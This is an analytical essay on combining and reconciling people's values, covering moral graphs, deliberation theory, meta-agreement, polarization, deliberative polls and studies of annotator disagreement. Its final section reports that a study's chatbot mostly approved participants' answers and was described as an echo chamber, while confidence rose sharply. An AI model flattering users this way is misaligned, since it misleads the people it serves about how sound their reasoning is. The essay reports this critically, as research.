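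The hope in the design post was that cycles would expose participants who were fighting for their own group instead of asking what was wise. In the trial, the researchers found one small cycle and ignored its edges. But majorities can form a cycle even when everyone is sincere, as with the hospital's three equal groups. A power struggle may also produce no cycle, because a group with 60% of the votes can win every comparison it cares about under simple majority rule. The stricter rule would prevent this by removing the contested edges, but that would leave another gap in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their process cannot resolve disputes in which one side must lose, and suggest separate models or a vote for those.

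### Whether expertise rises to the top

Klingefjord and colleagues claim that their process can find experts without anyone appointing them. For the abortion question, they counted a participant as an expert if she said in her interview that she had had or considered an abortion. A language model found 60 such interviews, which had produced 20 values. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in about 13 of the interviews (22%). As the researchers added more participants' edges, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

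This is what one would hope to see if indirect support helps people find wise values, but it covers only one value on one question. The researchers tracked only the most common of the experts' 20 values, and the others could have fallen. The woman who objected to her card would apparently count as an expert too, since she said she would have had an abortion. Her card was about following religious teaching, so the experts disagreed, and the rise of one of their values does not show that experts' values rose in general. Klingefjord and colleagues call the result "some evidence" and plan to test it on larger graphs.

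### Being represented and being reconciled

The trial asked what a chatbot should consider when a girl asks for advice, and people can agree about that while disagreeing about abortion. The 2023 report says that Republicans and Democrats agreed on values for the chatbot "despite having different views about abortion itself". Such agreement is useful to a company that needs one chatbot for both groups. In the hospital example, all hundred respondents could similarly agree that doctors should listen carefully and speak kindly, even if the forty still wanted the family told first.

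Two people can also feel represented while their conflict remains unresolved. Each may think their card expresses what they care about and has a fair place in the graph, even though the two cards recommend opposite things. To find out whether the graph had resolved their disagreement, the hospital would have to derive a policy from it and ask them both about actual patients. The 2023 report similarly notes that participants in its survey had judged only the process, and that their satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had consequences some of them disliked.

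### Thick models of value

In 2025 Edelman and colleagues made the moral graph the main example in a broader proposal for "thick models of value", which represent values with enough structure to show what they are for and how they relate to one another. Philosophers call a concept such as cruelty "thick" because it both describes an act and judges it, while "bad" only judges it.

The proposal targets both the reliance on bare preferences and what it calls "values-as-text", the practice of writing principles in ordinary language and leaving a model to interpret them. A chatbot told to "be helpful" might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse in order to help them learn, or explain the ideas without giving answers. The instruction doesn't specify which of these is helpful. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong may have unpredictable effects. People can also write slogans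 into such texts as easily as values.

Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to add structure:

- Limit what counts as a value, for instance to things people consider part of living well. Values cards do this.
- Require a link to real life, such as evidence that a community actually follows a norm or that a value came from facing a moral problem.
- Test whether a value stays useful across many people and situations, as honesty tends to.
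- Require each new value to improve on an older one, in the way that Taylor and Chang describe.

They compare this structure to a grammar, which determines how to form a sentence but not what to say. This structure would also let a model distinguish moral progress from mere change. A list of preferences records the turn against slavery as one ranking replacing another, without showing that people had good reasons for it.

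The comparison with grammar only partly holds. The woman who cared about religious truth lost part of her view when the chatbot fitted it into a card, so the format affected what she could say. Edelman and colleagues' rule about what counts as a value also depends on a view of what is good for people, as does the cleaned-up preference data they criticise. They can fairly reply that they state their view openly, so others can dispute it.

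*Accounting for Context* (2026) provides a formal argument for part of their case. It considers methods that combine people's moral judgements without regard to context, and shows that a broad class of them can violate the weak Pareto principle, which is the unanimity condition in Arrow's theorem. The paper links this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when someone pools the groups. An invented example from the hospital shows how such a reversal can happen:

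| Approach | Average rating with calm patients | Average rating with frightened patients | Average over all ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the patient first | 9 (10 ratings) | 5 (90 ratings) | 5.4 |
| Tell the patient at once | 8 (90 ratings) | 4 (10 ratings) | 7.6 |

Asking first is rated higher with both kinds of patient, but lower overall because most of its ratings come from the harder cases. A moral graph avoids this particular mistake by comparing two values within the same context. The paper suggests collecting "thicker" ethical information through structured dialogue and argument, which would let people reply, as they can't with the stories.

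### Work since the trial

Klingefjord and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were training a model on a new and larger moral graph. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to generate the training data artificially and have paid workers evaluate the model. A main risk, according to the proposal, was that a graph might have to be bigger than expected to improve on existing methods. The final report on the grant gives no results.

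The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications*, a list of projects, describes the larger graph as "synthetic". The institute released a model, whose description, *WiseLLama-8B*, says it was trained on artificial conversations about values. Artificial data can show whether a model can follow values cards. But a graph that a language model fills in by itself contains the model's predictions of what people find wise, and the moral graph was supposed to be based on asking them.

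As of April 2026, no title on the Meaning Alignment Institute's list of posts indicated a second trial with people, so the evidence that people can agree on which values are wiser still comes mainly from one sample of Americans. Klingefjord and colleagues say the process might work less well in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates.

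## How deliberation is supposed to change disagreement

Participants in the moral graph trial read their stories alone, so they couldn't raise or answer objections as people who deliberate can. In 1986 the political theorist Jon Elster summed up the boldest hope for deliberation, that a society would not need to combine preferences because "a rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences". Elster went on to criticise this view, and few theorists hold it today. List (2017) notes in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* that very few organisations manage to decide by pure consensus, and the Quakers are the usual example of a group that does.

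Talking can change a disagreement even if it doesn't produce unanimity. People can share facts, say what circumstances they have in mind, look for reasons others could accept, come to care about different things, or think of new options. A discussion may do one of these well and the others badly.

### Sharing facts

The best-known result about shared information is a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It concerns two people who each assign a probability to the same event, and it makes three assumptions:

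- They had the same probabilities before either received any private information. Economists call this a common prior.
- Both revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.
- Their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on.

Under these assumptions, the two probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have different evidence and never reveal it.

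Suppose Anna and Ben both started with a 50% probability that hearing a full prognosis improves most patients' last weeks. Anna then read a study whose results were four times as likely if the claim is true, which raised her probability to 80%. Ben saw something on a ward that was twice as likely if the claim is false, which lowered his to 33%. If they tell each other their new probabilities, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1, and both arrive at 67%.

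People often don't meet the first assumption. If Ben grew up expecting bad news to break people, he didn't start at 50%, and the theorem doesn't apply to him and Anna.

The theorem also covers only beliefs, not values. Anna might want doctors to tell patients whenever this is more likely than not to help. Ben might want to be 90% sure, because he thinks spoiling someone's last weeks is far worse than leaving them in ignorance. They can agree that the chance of helping is 67% and still disagree about what to do, because their thresholds still differ. *Two concepts of agreement* (List, 2002) gives a similar example, in which people agree about how an industrial development would affect the environment but not about whether this matters more than the economic benefits.

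Someone who believes in objective moral facts could reply that the claim "Ben's threshold is the right one" also has a probability. But Anna and Ben would then need a common prior about moral claims, and people who disagree about values may well lack one.

### Circumstances, reasons and values

A conversation can reveal which patients people have in mind, as it did when Anna and Ben exchanged descriptions. It also lets people ask about anything the descriptions leave out. For example, Anna can ask why the old man does not speak for himself. The hospital therefore doesn't have to know in advance which facts matter.

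People who speak in public also have to defend what they want. A doctor will persuade nobody by saying that telling the family first would spare him an awkward afternoon. Elster argued that speakers in a debate about the public good cannot openly appeal to their own interests, and that people who keep giving unselfish reasons find it hard not to start believing them. In the same year, the political theorist Robert Goodin wrote that people "launder" their preferences before presenting them to others. *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) quotes another political theorist, John Dryzek, who thinks the whole point of deliberation is to eliminate preferences that people cannot defend publicly.

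The first effect changes only what people say, since the doctor can claim to be protecting his patients. It can also silence sincere views, such as that of the woman who cared about religious truth. She had a reason for her position, but not one that a Muslim or a Buddhist could accept.

Hearing other people can also change what someone cares about for its own sake. A respondent who thought of honesty as reciting the facts might listen to a widow and come to care whether patients feel alone with the news. This could be a gain in Taylor and Chang's sense. But the political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that discussion seldom seems to change anyone's mind about the question being discussed. He says people's opinions form a network, so persuasion tends to work indirectly or after a delay.

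List describes a theorem about what such changes would require. Imagine a procedure that takes everyone's rankings of three or more options before a discussion and returns their rankings afterwards. We might want it to meet five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people start with.
- It leaves everyone with a consistent ranking.
- It preserves any unanimous agreement.
- It does not make anyone always ignore their own starting view.
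- People's final rankings of any two options depend only on how everyone ranked those two at the start.

The only procedure that meets all five conditions is one in which nobody ever changes their mind. List considers the last condition too strict, and this seems right. Other respondents' views on asking patients could reasonably affect how someone compares telling patients with speaking to the family. But without this condition, people may be able to influence others by misreporting their own views.

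### How talking can end a majority cycle

Discussion can also produce new options, such as asking patients how much they want to know. If everyone likes this option best, the dispute is over. But a third option also makes a majority cycle possible, as with the hospital's three equal-sized groups. Group 1 ranked the options, from best to worst, as tell, ask, family first; group 2 ranked them ask, family first, tell; and group 3 ranked them family first, tell, ask.

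Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, argued that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie on one line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, used this argument to show that deliberation can get around results such as Arrow's theorem. They rely on *meta-agreement*, which is agreement on what a dispute is about without agreement on the answer.

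List divides the process into three steps. First, participants agree on one dimension that captures the dispute. The three groups might agree that they are arguing about how far doctors should deal with the patient rather than the family. Next, they agree on where each option lies on this dimension, with "tell the patient" at one end, "family first" at the other, and "ask the patient" in between. Finally, each person picks a favourite position and ranks the other options by how close they are to it.

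Group 3's ranking does not fit this line, because it puts the middle option last. The group's reason was that asking patients gives away the bad news. Now suppose a nurse points out that the hospital could ask all patients when they are admitted, before there is any news. Group 3 accepts this and moves asking up to second place, ahead of telling. The majorities change as follows:

| Comparison | Before | After |
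| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell or ask | Tell, by two-thirds | Ask, by two-thirds |
| Ask or family first | Ask, by two-thirds | Ask, by two-thirds |
| Family first or tell | Family first, by two-thirds | Family first, by two-thirds |

Asking now beats both other options, so the cycle is gone. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences always produce a winner of this kind. If we line people up by their favourites, the middle person's favourite wins. If someone proposes an option to the right of it, the middle person and everyone to the left will oppose the proposal, and together they are a majority. The same holds for options to the left, which the middle person and everyone to the right will oppose.

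The groups still disagree about values. Each has the same first choice as before, and the third group still thinks families should hear bad news first. They have resolved their disagreement only in the sense that they have reached a decision.

Asking wins if just over half of the third group, or just over a sixth of all respondents, change their ranking. List cites studies finding that consistent majorities are likely if 75% of people, or even fewer, have preferences that fit the same line.

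The practical benefit may be small, because List also reports several studies suggesting that majority cycles are rare even without deliberation. But meta-agreement could still help people understand a decision. The hospital's respondents would know what the winning policy is a compromise between, which they could not learn from a vote count.

### Doubts about meta-agreement

Each of the three steps can fail. The economist Jonathan Aldred pointed out that some dimensions, such as hair colour, have no natural order. Even when a dimension has an order, people may prefer both ends to the middle. For example, someone might like very short and very long hair but nothing in between.

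Ottonelli and Porello argue that the first step requires more than it seems to. If all the respondents agreed that only how much the patient learns mattered, they would all rank telling first and have nothing left to disagree about. To disagree along a line, they need a value at each end, such as candour and protection, and must agree that more of one means less of the other. Someone who wants doctors to sit down with the patient and the daughters together could reject that trade-off because she thinks the meeting would be both candid and protective.

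The second step requires agreement about meanings and facts. The third group changed its ranking because it believed the nurse. If most of its members had thought patients would still guess the news, the cycle would have remained. Ottonelli and Porello note that in many political disputes, people likewise share a goal but disagree about which policy serves it.

They conclude that meta-agreement can be harder to reach than plain agreement on a ranking. In many countries, for instance, different kinds of feminists and liberals have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while meaning different things by it. Meta-agreement would require them to settle on one meaning first. Meta-agreement also turns differences into opposition by placing people's values at opposite ends of a line.

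This is a good argument against the claim that meta-agreement is easy to reach and leaves room for many outlooks. It is a weaker argument against the claim that talking can end cycles. List accepts that preferences can be single-peaked even if people do not see the dispute in the same way, and a cycle can end even if some people's rankings are not single-peaked. But if talking ends a cycle without meta-agreement, we need another explanation of why it helped.

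Supporters of meta-agreement think rationality requires the third step, so they consider anyone who agrees on the line but still ranks the middle option last irrational. Roy and Abou Zeid (2023), in *Meta-agreement and Rational Single-Peaked Preferences*, doubt this, partly because two good things can be worth less together than separately. For example, a respondent may think that either the doctor or the family can take charge, but that mixing the two leaves everybody unsure who is responsible. If she thinks asking patients mixes them in this way, she could reasonably keep the third group's original ranking.

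### Disputes with several dimensions

List thinks agreeing on a single dimension is the hardest step, and some disputes have several. The hospital's dispute is about who hears the news first, but also about how much the doctor says and when.

With three options, preferences are single-peaked exactly when there is an option that nobody ranks last. That option can go in the middle of the line. In the original cycle, each option was last for one of the groups. Suppose the first group cares most about how much patients learn, the second about who decides, and the third about distress. They could all recognise that these three things are at stake without changing their rankings, and the cycle would continue.

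The problem is worse when there are many possible compromises. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that when options differ along two or more dimensions, one that beats all others generally exists only if people's favourites are balanced around it in a very particular way.

Miller argues that a deliberating group may be able to choose a voting rule that suits the issue. The hospital, for example, could vote on each question separately, so that each vote concerns only one dimension. But separate votes work badly if someone's answer to one question depends on how the other is decided. Ben might want doctors to give every detail if the daughters hear first, but only an outline if the patient does.

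Some cycles can end even if the dispute has several dimensions. List describes Amartya Sen's weaker condition, which requires only that every set of three options include one that nobody ranks first, nobody ranks second or nobody ranks last. He adds that theorists have focused on single-peaked preferences partly because it is easier to explain how talking could produce them.

### Unequal influence

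All this assumes that people respond to reasons, but they may also respond to who is speaking. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a model in which people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of everyone's.

Suppose a physician, a nurse and a former patient's daughter discuss how much doctors should tell patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. They start at 9, 5 and 1. If they weigh all three opinions equally, they will agree on 5. If all three give the physician's opinion a weight of 60% and the others 20% each, they will agree on 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6. The result is the same whether the physician deserves the extra weight for knowing more about patients or gets it just for being a physician.

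The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in 1997 that deliberation favours people who can present their views in ways others recognise as reasonable, and that they often already have advantages. If she is right, requiring reasons that others could accept may make influence less equal. The daughter, for example, may know more than anyone else in the room about how silence affects a family, but express it as a story about her father.

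Unequal influence can even produce single-peaked preferences. List mentions that people may copy opinion leaders whose preferences happen to be single-peaked. So if a cycle disappears after a discussion, this does not show that the participants understood the dispute any better.

Discussion can also fail when people hardly listen to each other. In a model by Juan Perote-Peña and Ashley Piggins, which List reviews, people can persuade only those whose rankings are similar enough to their own. If the rankings have to be almost identical, discussion cannot reliably lead the group to the right answer. If people are open to less similar rankings, discussion can do so, but only with a suitable voting rule and careful planning of who talks to whom and in what order.

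In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated groups whose members revised their rankings in response to each other's. When members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create inconsistent group preferences instead of removing them, whether or not the members reached meta-agreement.

### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

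If the hospital had the respondents who favour telling patients and those who favour the family talk in separate rooms, the two groups might end up further apart. Members of a like-minded group often hold a more extreme version of their shared view after talking, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called *group polarization*.

Sunstein's first explanation is that such a group hears a lopsided set of arguments. Suppose each of three people knows two arguments for telling patients and one for speaking to the family first, and no two people know the same argument. If every argument doubles the odds in favour of its side, each person starts with odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% probability, that telling patients is the better policy. Once they share their arguments, each person knows six for telling patients and three for speaking to the family first, which raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%.

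| Group | Before talking | After talking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three people who lean towards telling | 67% | 89% |
| Three people who lean towards the family | 33% | 11% |
| All six together | 67% or 33% | 50% |

The two groups in this example move apart without anyone being biased or careless, because each group hears only the arguments its own members know. If all six people talked together, they would hear nine arguments on each side.

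The second explanation is that people care what others think of them. Someone who sees himself as a firm defender of patients' rights may discover that everyone else in the group is just as firm, and take a stronger position to keep his standing among them. Sunstein also points out that people become more confident when others agree with them, and confident people tend to hold more extreme views.

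Mixing people with different views should reduce polarization, which List notes researchers have observed especially in homogeneous groups. But he adds that preferences can be both polarized and single-peaked. Single-peaked preferences guarantee a stable winner, but that winner may not be the moderate option. Suppose the hospital's middle group disappears, leaving 55 respondents who most want to tell patients and 45 who most want to speak to the family first, with asking as everyone's second choice. There is no cycle, but the middle person on the line now wants to tell patients, so that policy wins.

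### Agreement that full information would undo

Sharing information leads Aumann's two people to agree because they differ only in their evidence. If people also want different things, sharing information can make them disagree more. In *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025) simulated groups in which this happens.

Each group has six members, three of each of two types, who discuss options A, B and C. There are 90 arguments, 30 for each option, and each member starts with 15 at random. A member's estimate of an option is the total weight of the arguments they know for it. Arguments for A count for more with the first type, arguments for B count for more with the second type, and arguments for C count equally with both. When the two types differ a lot, someone who knew all 90 arguments would value the options like this:

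| Type | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

When they differ only a little, the numbers are 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1.6 and 0.4. In both cases, if fully informed, three members would prefer A and three would prefer B.

In each round, one member gives another an argument. "Advocates" tend to argue for the option they currently like best. "Diplomats" do the same, but never argue for the option their listener likes least. The discussion ends when all six members have the same favourite or when consensus has become impossible. Stein and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions for each combination and counted how often the group reached consensus.

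| Members | The types differ a little | The types differ a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advocates | 95% | 8% |
| Diplomats | 16% | 41% |

When the types differ only a little, the arguments members happen to start with largely determine what they prefer. If most of them favour A by chance, advocates will keep repeating the case for A until the others agree. The group may then unanimously choose an option that is actually the worst for half its members. Diplomats rarely do this, because a single member who likes A least will never hear an argument for it.

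When the types differ a lot, members mostly know from the start what suits them. Advocates then argue for A or B and reach a deadlock. Diplomats avoid the option their listener likes least, so they often argue for C. Eventually everyone may know so many arguments for C that it seems best to all of them, although it is really everyone's second choice.

All these agreements depend on ending the discussion early. If the members kept talking until everyone had heard all 90 arguments, they would disagree again. The pattern also held when only four or five of the six members had to agree.

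The model is much simpler than a real discussion. Its members know each other's current favourites, add up arguments like numbers and never change what they care about. Stein and colleagues present it as an exploration of what could happen, not a description of how people behave. They do not claim that disagreement is always better than an ill-informed consensus, since in a health crisis a quick decision may matter more than an accurate one.

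By contrast, if all its respondents came to support asking patients, the hospital could have them look for arguments that nobody had raised yet and then check whether they still agreed. Stein and colleagues leave open whether real groups would stop talking as soon as they agreed.

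## What experiments with deliberation have found

In Stein and colleagues' simulations, only arguments could change people's minds. People in real groups may also change an answer to fit in, or because explaining it made them notice a mistake. Experiments can help separate these causes by having some participants go through only part of the process, such as seeing how others voted without hearing their reasons.

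### Deliberative polls

Much of the evidence about ordinary citizens comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. The organisers survey a random sample of people and give them a briefing paper with arguments for and against several proposals. Participants then spend a day or more talking in small groups with a trained moderator and questioning experts who disagree with each other. Afterwards, they answer the same survey again.

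In 2013 Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean used these polls to test whether deliberation makes preferences more single-peaked, comparing the same people's rankings before and after. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit one ordering of the options along a line. For the hospital's three equal groups, that share rose from two-thirds before the nurse spoke to 100% after the third group moved "ask the patient" up to second place.

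List and colleagues found that preferences moved closer to single-peakedness after deliberation, especially on less prominent issues and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about the proposals themselves did not generally increase. The participants were like the hospital's third group, which changed its ranking but kept its first choice.

This is good evidence that something in a deliberative poll gives disagreements more structure, but the cause may not be the discussion. Everyone reads the same briefing paper, which has to present the options in some way. Participants may have learned from the paper, rather than from each other, to see the options as lying on a line.

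America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll in Texas, brought together a national sample of registered voters for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other issues. A separate comparison group answered the same surveys without attending. On the proposals that had divided the parties most, Republicans and Democrats who attended generally moved closer together. For example, many Republicans stopped supporting a requirement that undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live there legally, and many Democrats stopped supporting government-funded bonds for newborn children.

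The comparison group makes it unlikely that outside events caused these changes. But the survey questions were about policies, so the answers don't show whether people's values changed. A Democrat who learned how much the bonds would cost could stop supporting them without caring any less about poor children. A Republican who met people affected by immigration rules could come to care more about those people, or could just learn that the rules work differently than he had thought.

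About a year later, the researchers found that attendees were more likely to have voted than the comparison group. They attributed this to greater political engagement, which can last even if views on particular policies do not. A 2021 follow-up on climate and energy, held online with software moderating the small groups, also brought the parties closer on many proposals.

### Groups that moved apart

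David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie got the opposite result in Colorado. They recruited people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, and put them in small groups with others from their own city to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions anonymously before and after the discussion.

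After deliberating, liberal groups became more liberal and conservative groups more conservative. Members of the same group also ended up with more similar views. Their anonymous answers shifted too, so they weren't only pretending to agree in front of the others. But anonymous answers can't rule out that someone sincerely adopted a view because everyone around them held it.

Unlike deliberative polls, the Colorado groups had like-minded members, no trained moderator, and no balanced briefing paper. Each difference could matter for a separate reason.

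A briefing paper can supply arguments that nobody in the group knows. The three people in the earlier example became surer that doctors should tell patients because most of the arguments they shared were on that side. A paper with all nine arguments for each side would have brought them to 50%, even though they had met nobody who disagreed with them. So if people become more extreme because they hear more arguments for one side, a good briefing paper can have the same effect as a mixed group.

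A briefing paper would help less if people become more extreme to keep their standing among allies. Mixing the groups should reduce that pressure, because a firm position would no longer impress everyone in the room. A moderator can also help by inviting quiet members to speak and asking for objections, neither of which requires knowing the arguments.

In a Finnish experiment published in 2015, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä formed like-minded groups to discuss immigration, but gave them moderators and rules. The groups did not become more extreme, and opponents of immigration became more tolerant. This suggests that putting like-minded people together is not enough to make them more extreme, and that how the discussion is run matters.

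### Arguments between annotators

When annotators judge questions with known answers, researchers can test whether discussion makes them more accurate as well as more likely to agree. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked annotators whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a particular place. Under the task's complicated rules, holding national office counted as having lived in the country, but working in a city did not count as having lived there.

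In one experiment, 51 annotators just answered the questions. Another 116 also wrote a justification for each answer, read an argument for the opposite answer, and had a chance to change their minds.

| Annotators | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Answered only | 59% |
| Wrote justifications, before changing any answers | 66% |
| Same annotators, after reading opposing arguments | 71% |

More than half of the 12-point difference appeared before opposing arguments changed any answers. Having to write a justification may make people check their own reasoning, whether or not anyone replies. Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the annotators who completed the longer task were already better at it.

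Bad arguments could also change people's minds. In an early version, almost as many annotators gave up a correct answer after reading a poor argument as corrected a wrong one after reading a good argument. Annotators changed their answers 46% of the time after reading arguments written by the researchers, compared with 20% after reading other annotators' arguments, but the changes were no more likely to be corrections.

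The complete system kept only annotators who wrote relatively complex justifications. For the same cost, it reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a weighted vote based on Dawid and Skene's method. Adding voters never raised voting's accuracy above 65%, because most annotators were wrong about the remaining questions. On those questions, more votes made the wrong answer more likely to win, the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem.

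Drapeau and colleagues chose 20 difficult sentences for which the correct answer was always yes. Anything that made annotators more likely to say yes would therefore have raised their accuracy, even if their reasoning did not improve.

*Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd* (Chen, 2023) presents Cicero, a system that, unlike MicroTalk, let annotators reply to the arguments they read. Cicero was more accurate than MicroTalk's method on the same type of question, but more expensive because people had to be online at the same time.

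### Which disagreements discussion resolves

Most questions about values have no known correct answer to check against, and discussion may rightly leave some disagreements unresolved. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) studied 316 American annotators on two tasks: deciding whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place, and the more subjective task of deciding whether an Amazon review was sarcastic.

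The researchers put annotators into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Group members chatted in two rounds, then privately chose one of the two answers or "irresolvable". A disagreement counted as resolved only if everyone who remained in the group chose the same answer. Some people dropped out, so a third of the 308 groups analysed had just one person on each side.

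Whether a group resolved a disagreement depended on what its members thought had caused it. In the study's statistical model, the odds of resolution were 88% lower if everyone called the case subjective than if nobody did. They were about 77% lower if everyone blamed an unclear definition or if everyone blamed contradictory evidence in the text. Blaming missing context did not significantly lower the odds. Among resolved cases with a known answer, groups that blamed missing context were more likely to have reached the correct answer.

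This fits the idea that discussion resolves disagreements caused by missing information more easily than those caused by different standards. But annotators gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

Surprisingly, groups were less likely to resolve a disagreement if all their members wrote about the same amount. When one person does most of the writing, the others may be giving in, or that person may have the best argument. In cases with known answers, groups with more unequal contributions were also more likely to reach the right answer, which gives some support to the second explanation.

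### Testing for conformity

Schaekermann and colleagues tested whether lone dissenters gave in to the majority. Groups that began split two to one ended with the majority's answer about half the time, and the researchers concluded that their method discouraged conformity.

This test is weak because the groups that did not adopt the majority's answer include those that stayed divided as well as those that adopted the dissenter's. If half the groups adopted the majority's answer, 45% stayed divided and 5% adopted the dissenter's, the test would give the same result, even though majorities won ten times as often as dissenters. The researchers also offered a bonus when everyone in a group chose the expert's answer, which gave members a financial reason to agree.

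The comparison with annotators who had no discussion is more convincing. One group of 26 saw how others had voted and could change their answers, and another group of 24 could change their answers without seeing votes. Only the annotators who discussed their answers became significantly more accurate on the factual task. If people improved only by following the majority, seeing the votes should have helped too, so reasons or information from the discussion probably caused the improvement. The comparison groups were small, though, and the result covers a task with official rules, where one annotator could point out a rule that another had missed.

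### Context for some items, discussion for others

A hospital has limited time, so it would help to know which questions need more context and which need discussion. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tried to work this out from people's first answers. Annotators marked a range of acceptable ratings for each item instead of a single rating. A wide range means the annotator finds the item ambiguous. If two annotators give narrow ranges that are far apart, each is fairly sure but they disagree.

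Chen and Zhang measure ambiguity as the average width of people's ranges. To measure disagreement, they calculate how much of each person's range overlaps with another person's, then subtract the overlap expected by chance, since wide ranges often overlap by accident. They reverse the sign so that a higher score means more disagreement.

Suppose Anna and Ben mark ranges on a scale from 0, "family first", to 1, "tell the patient". The scores would be:

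| Anna's range | Ben's range | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under Chen and Zhang's method, the most ambiguous items get more context. Items that are not especially ambiguous but are among the most contested go to a small group for discussion. The group writes a general guideline for similar cases, but doesn't have to agree on a rating. The guideline then becomes part of everyone's instructions.

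Chen and Zhang tested context and deliberation by having annotators rate 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 online comments for toxicity. The added context for a word pair was a sentence using each word, and for a comment it was the comment it replied to. Forty people discussed items in groups of two or three and produced six guidelines for word pairs and five for comments. One guideline for comments was that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic.

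| Measure | Word pairs | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity of the most ambiguous 10%, after adding context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement on the most contested 10%, after adding guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Disagreement on all items, after adding context | +2.1% | +3.5% |

The first two rows each cover only five items per task. Items chosen for their extreme scores also tend to score less extremely the next time, even if nothing has changed. That cannot explain the whole result, because it would have lowered the scores equally with guidelines or context. Context reduced the ambiguity of the most ambiguous items, but guidelines did not do so significantly. Guidelines reduced disagreement on the most contested items, but context did not do so significantly.

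Chen and Zhang also recruited new annotators for each condition, so the annotators whose disagreement fell had only read the guidelines and had not discussed the items themselves. Their ratings may have been more similar because they were following a rule. Someone can think an insult to a government policy is toxic and still rate it as harmless because that is the rule. The experiment therefore shows that a discussion can produce useful rules, but not that it changes anyone's values.

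Applying the guidelines to all 50 items in a task had no significant effect on ambiguity or disagreement. On the most contested word pairs, the guidelines reduced disagreement but made the pairs seem more ambiguous, perhaps because they gave annotators more to consider. Adding context slightly increased disagreement across all items, though not significantly by the researchers' standard. A parent comment might show what an insult refers to, and so reveal that people disagree about whether it is acceptable.

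Chen and Zhang then simulated applying remedies to items according to their scores. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly, partly because at most 20% of the items received any remedy. They suggest repeating the process, so that an item can go to discussion once context has made it less ambiguous.

This approach would misclassify Anna and Ben's disagreement. Each pictures a particular patient and is quite sure what the doctor should do, so their ranges would look like those in the last row of the first table. The method would send them to discussion, although all they need is context. Missing context leads to wide ranges only when people notice that it is missing. The mistake might do little harm here, since Anna and Ben would probably discover in conversation that they had different patients in mind, and could propose a guideline about following the patient's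 request.

### Discussing an answer with a chatbot

Live group discussion is hard to schedule and can take a long time. In Schaekermann and colleagues' study, some participants spent up to four hours on ten items. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) replaced the other people with a chatbot that asked annotators to explain and defend their answers. The chatbot ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model from 2024. They told it to stay neutral and not to use outside knowledge.

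The 133 American participants each judged one review and one sentence from the 2018 study. They discussed both answers with the chatbot and could then change them. Khadar and colleagues compared the results with the 2018 data.

| Measure | Chatbot | Group discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed their answer about a sentence | 23.9% | 7.6% |
| Changed their answer about sarcasm | 6.2% | 11.4% |
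| Accuracy on sentences, before and after | 53.5%, 64.8% | 47.2%, 48.9% |
| "Very sure" of their answer, before and after | 57.5%, 85.3% | 65.7%, 66.4% |

The difference for sarcasm could be due to chance. The chatbot seems to have worked better than group discussion on the factual task, but participants were not randomly assigned to a method, and the two studies recruited people seven years apart on different websites. The group figures also include some answers that participants never discussed because there was too little disagreement, which makes group discussion look less effective than it was.

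The accuracy figures for the chatbot come from only 71 answers, of which 38 were correct at first and 46 were correct afterward. The whole net gain came from people who had wrongly said that a sentence expressed the relation and then changed their minds. The chatbot sometimes told participants, incorrectly, that the sentence had to state the relation explicitly, so some may have become stricter without reasoning better.

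The large rise in confidence is also hard to interpret. The chatbot's most common type of message approved the participant's answer, and several people said it made them feel validated. One called it "an echo chamber", and another said they could "steam roll the AI". Unlike a person who disagrees, the chatbot was supposed to have no view of its own to defend. Participants could use it to examine their own reasons, but not to learn which patient someone else had in mind.

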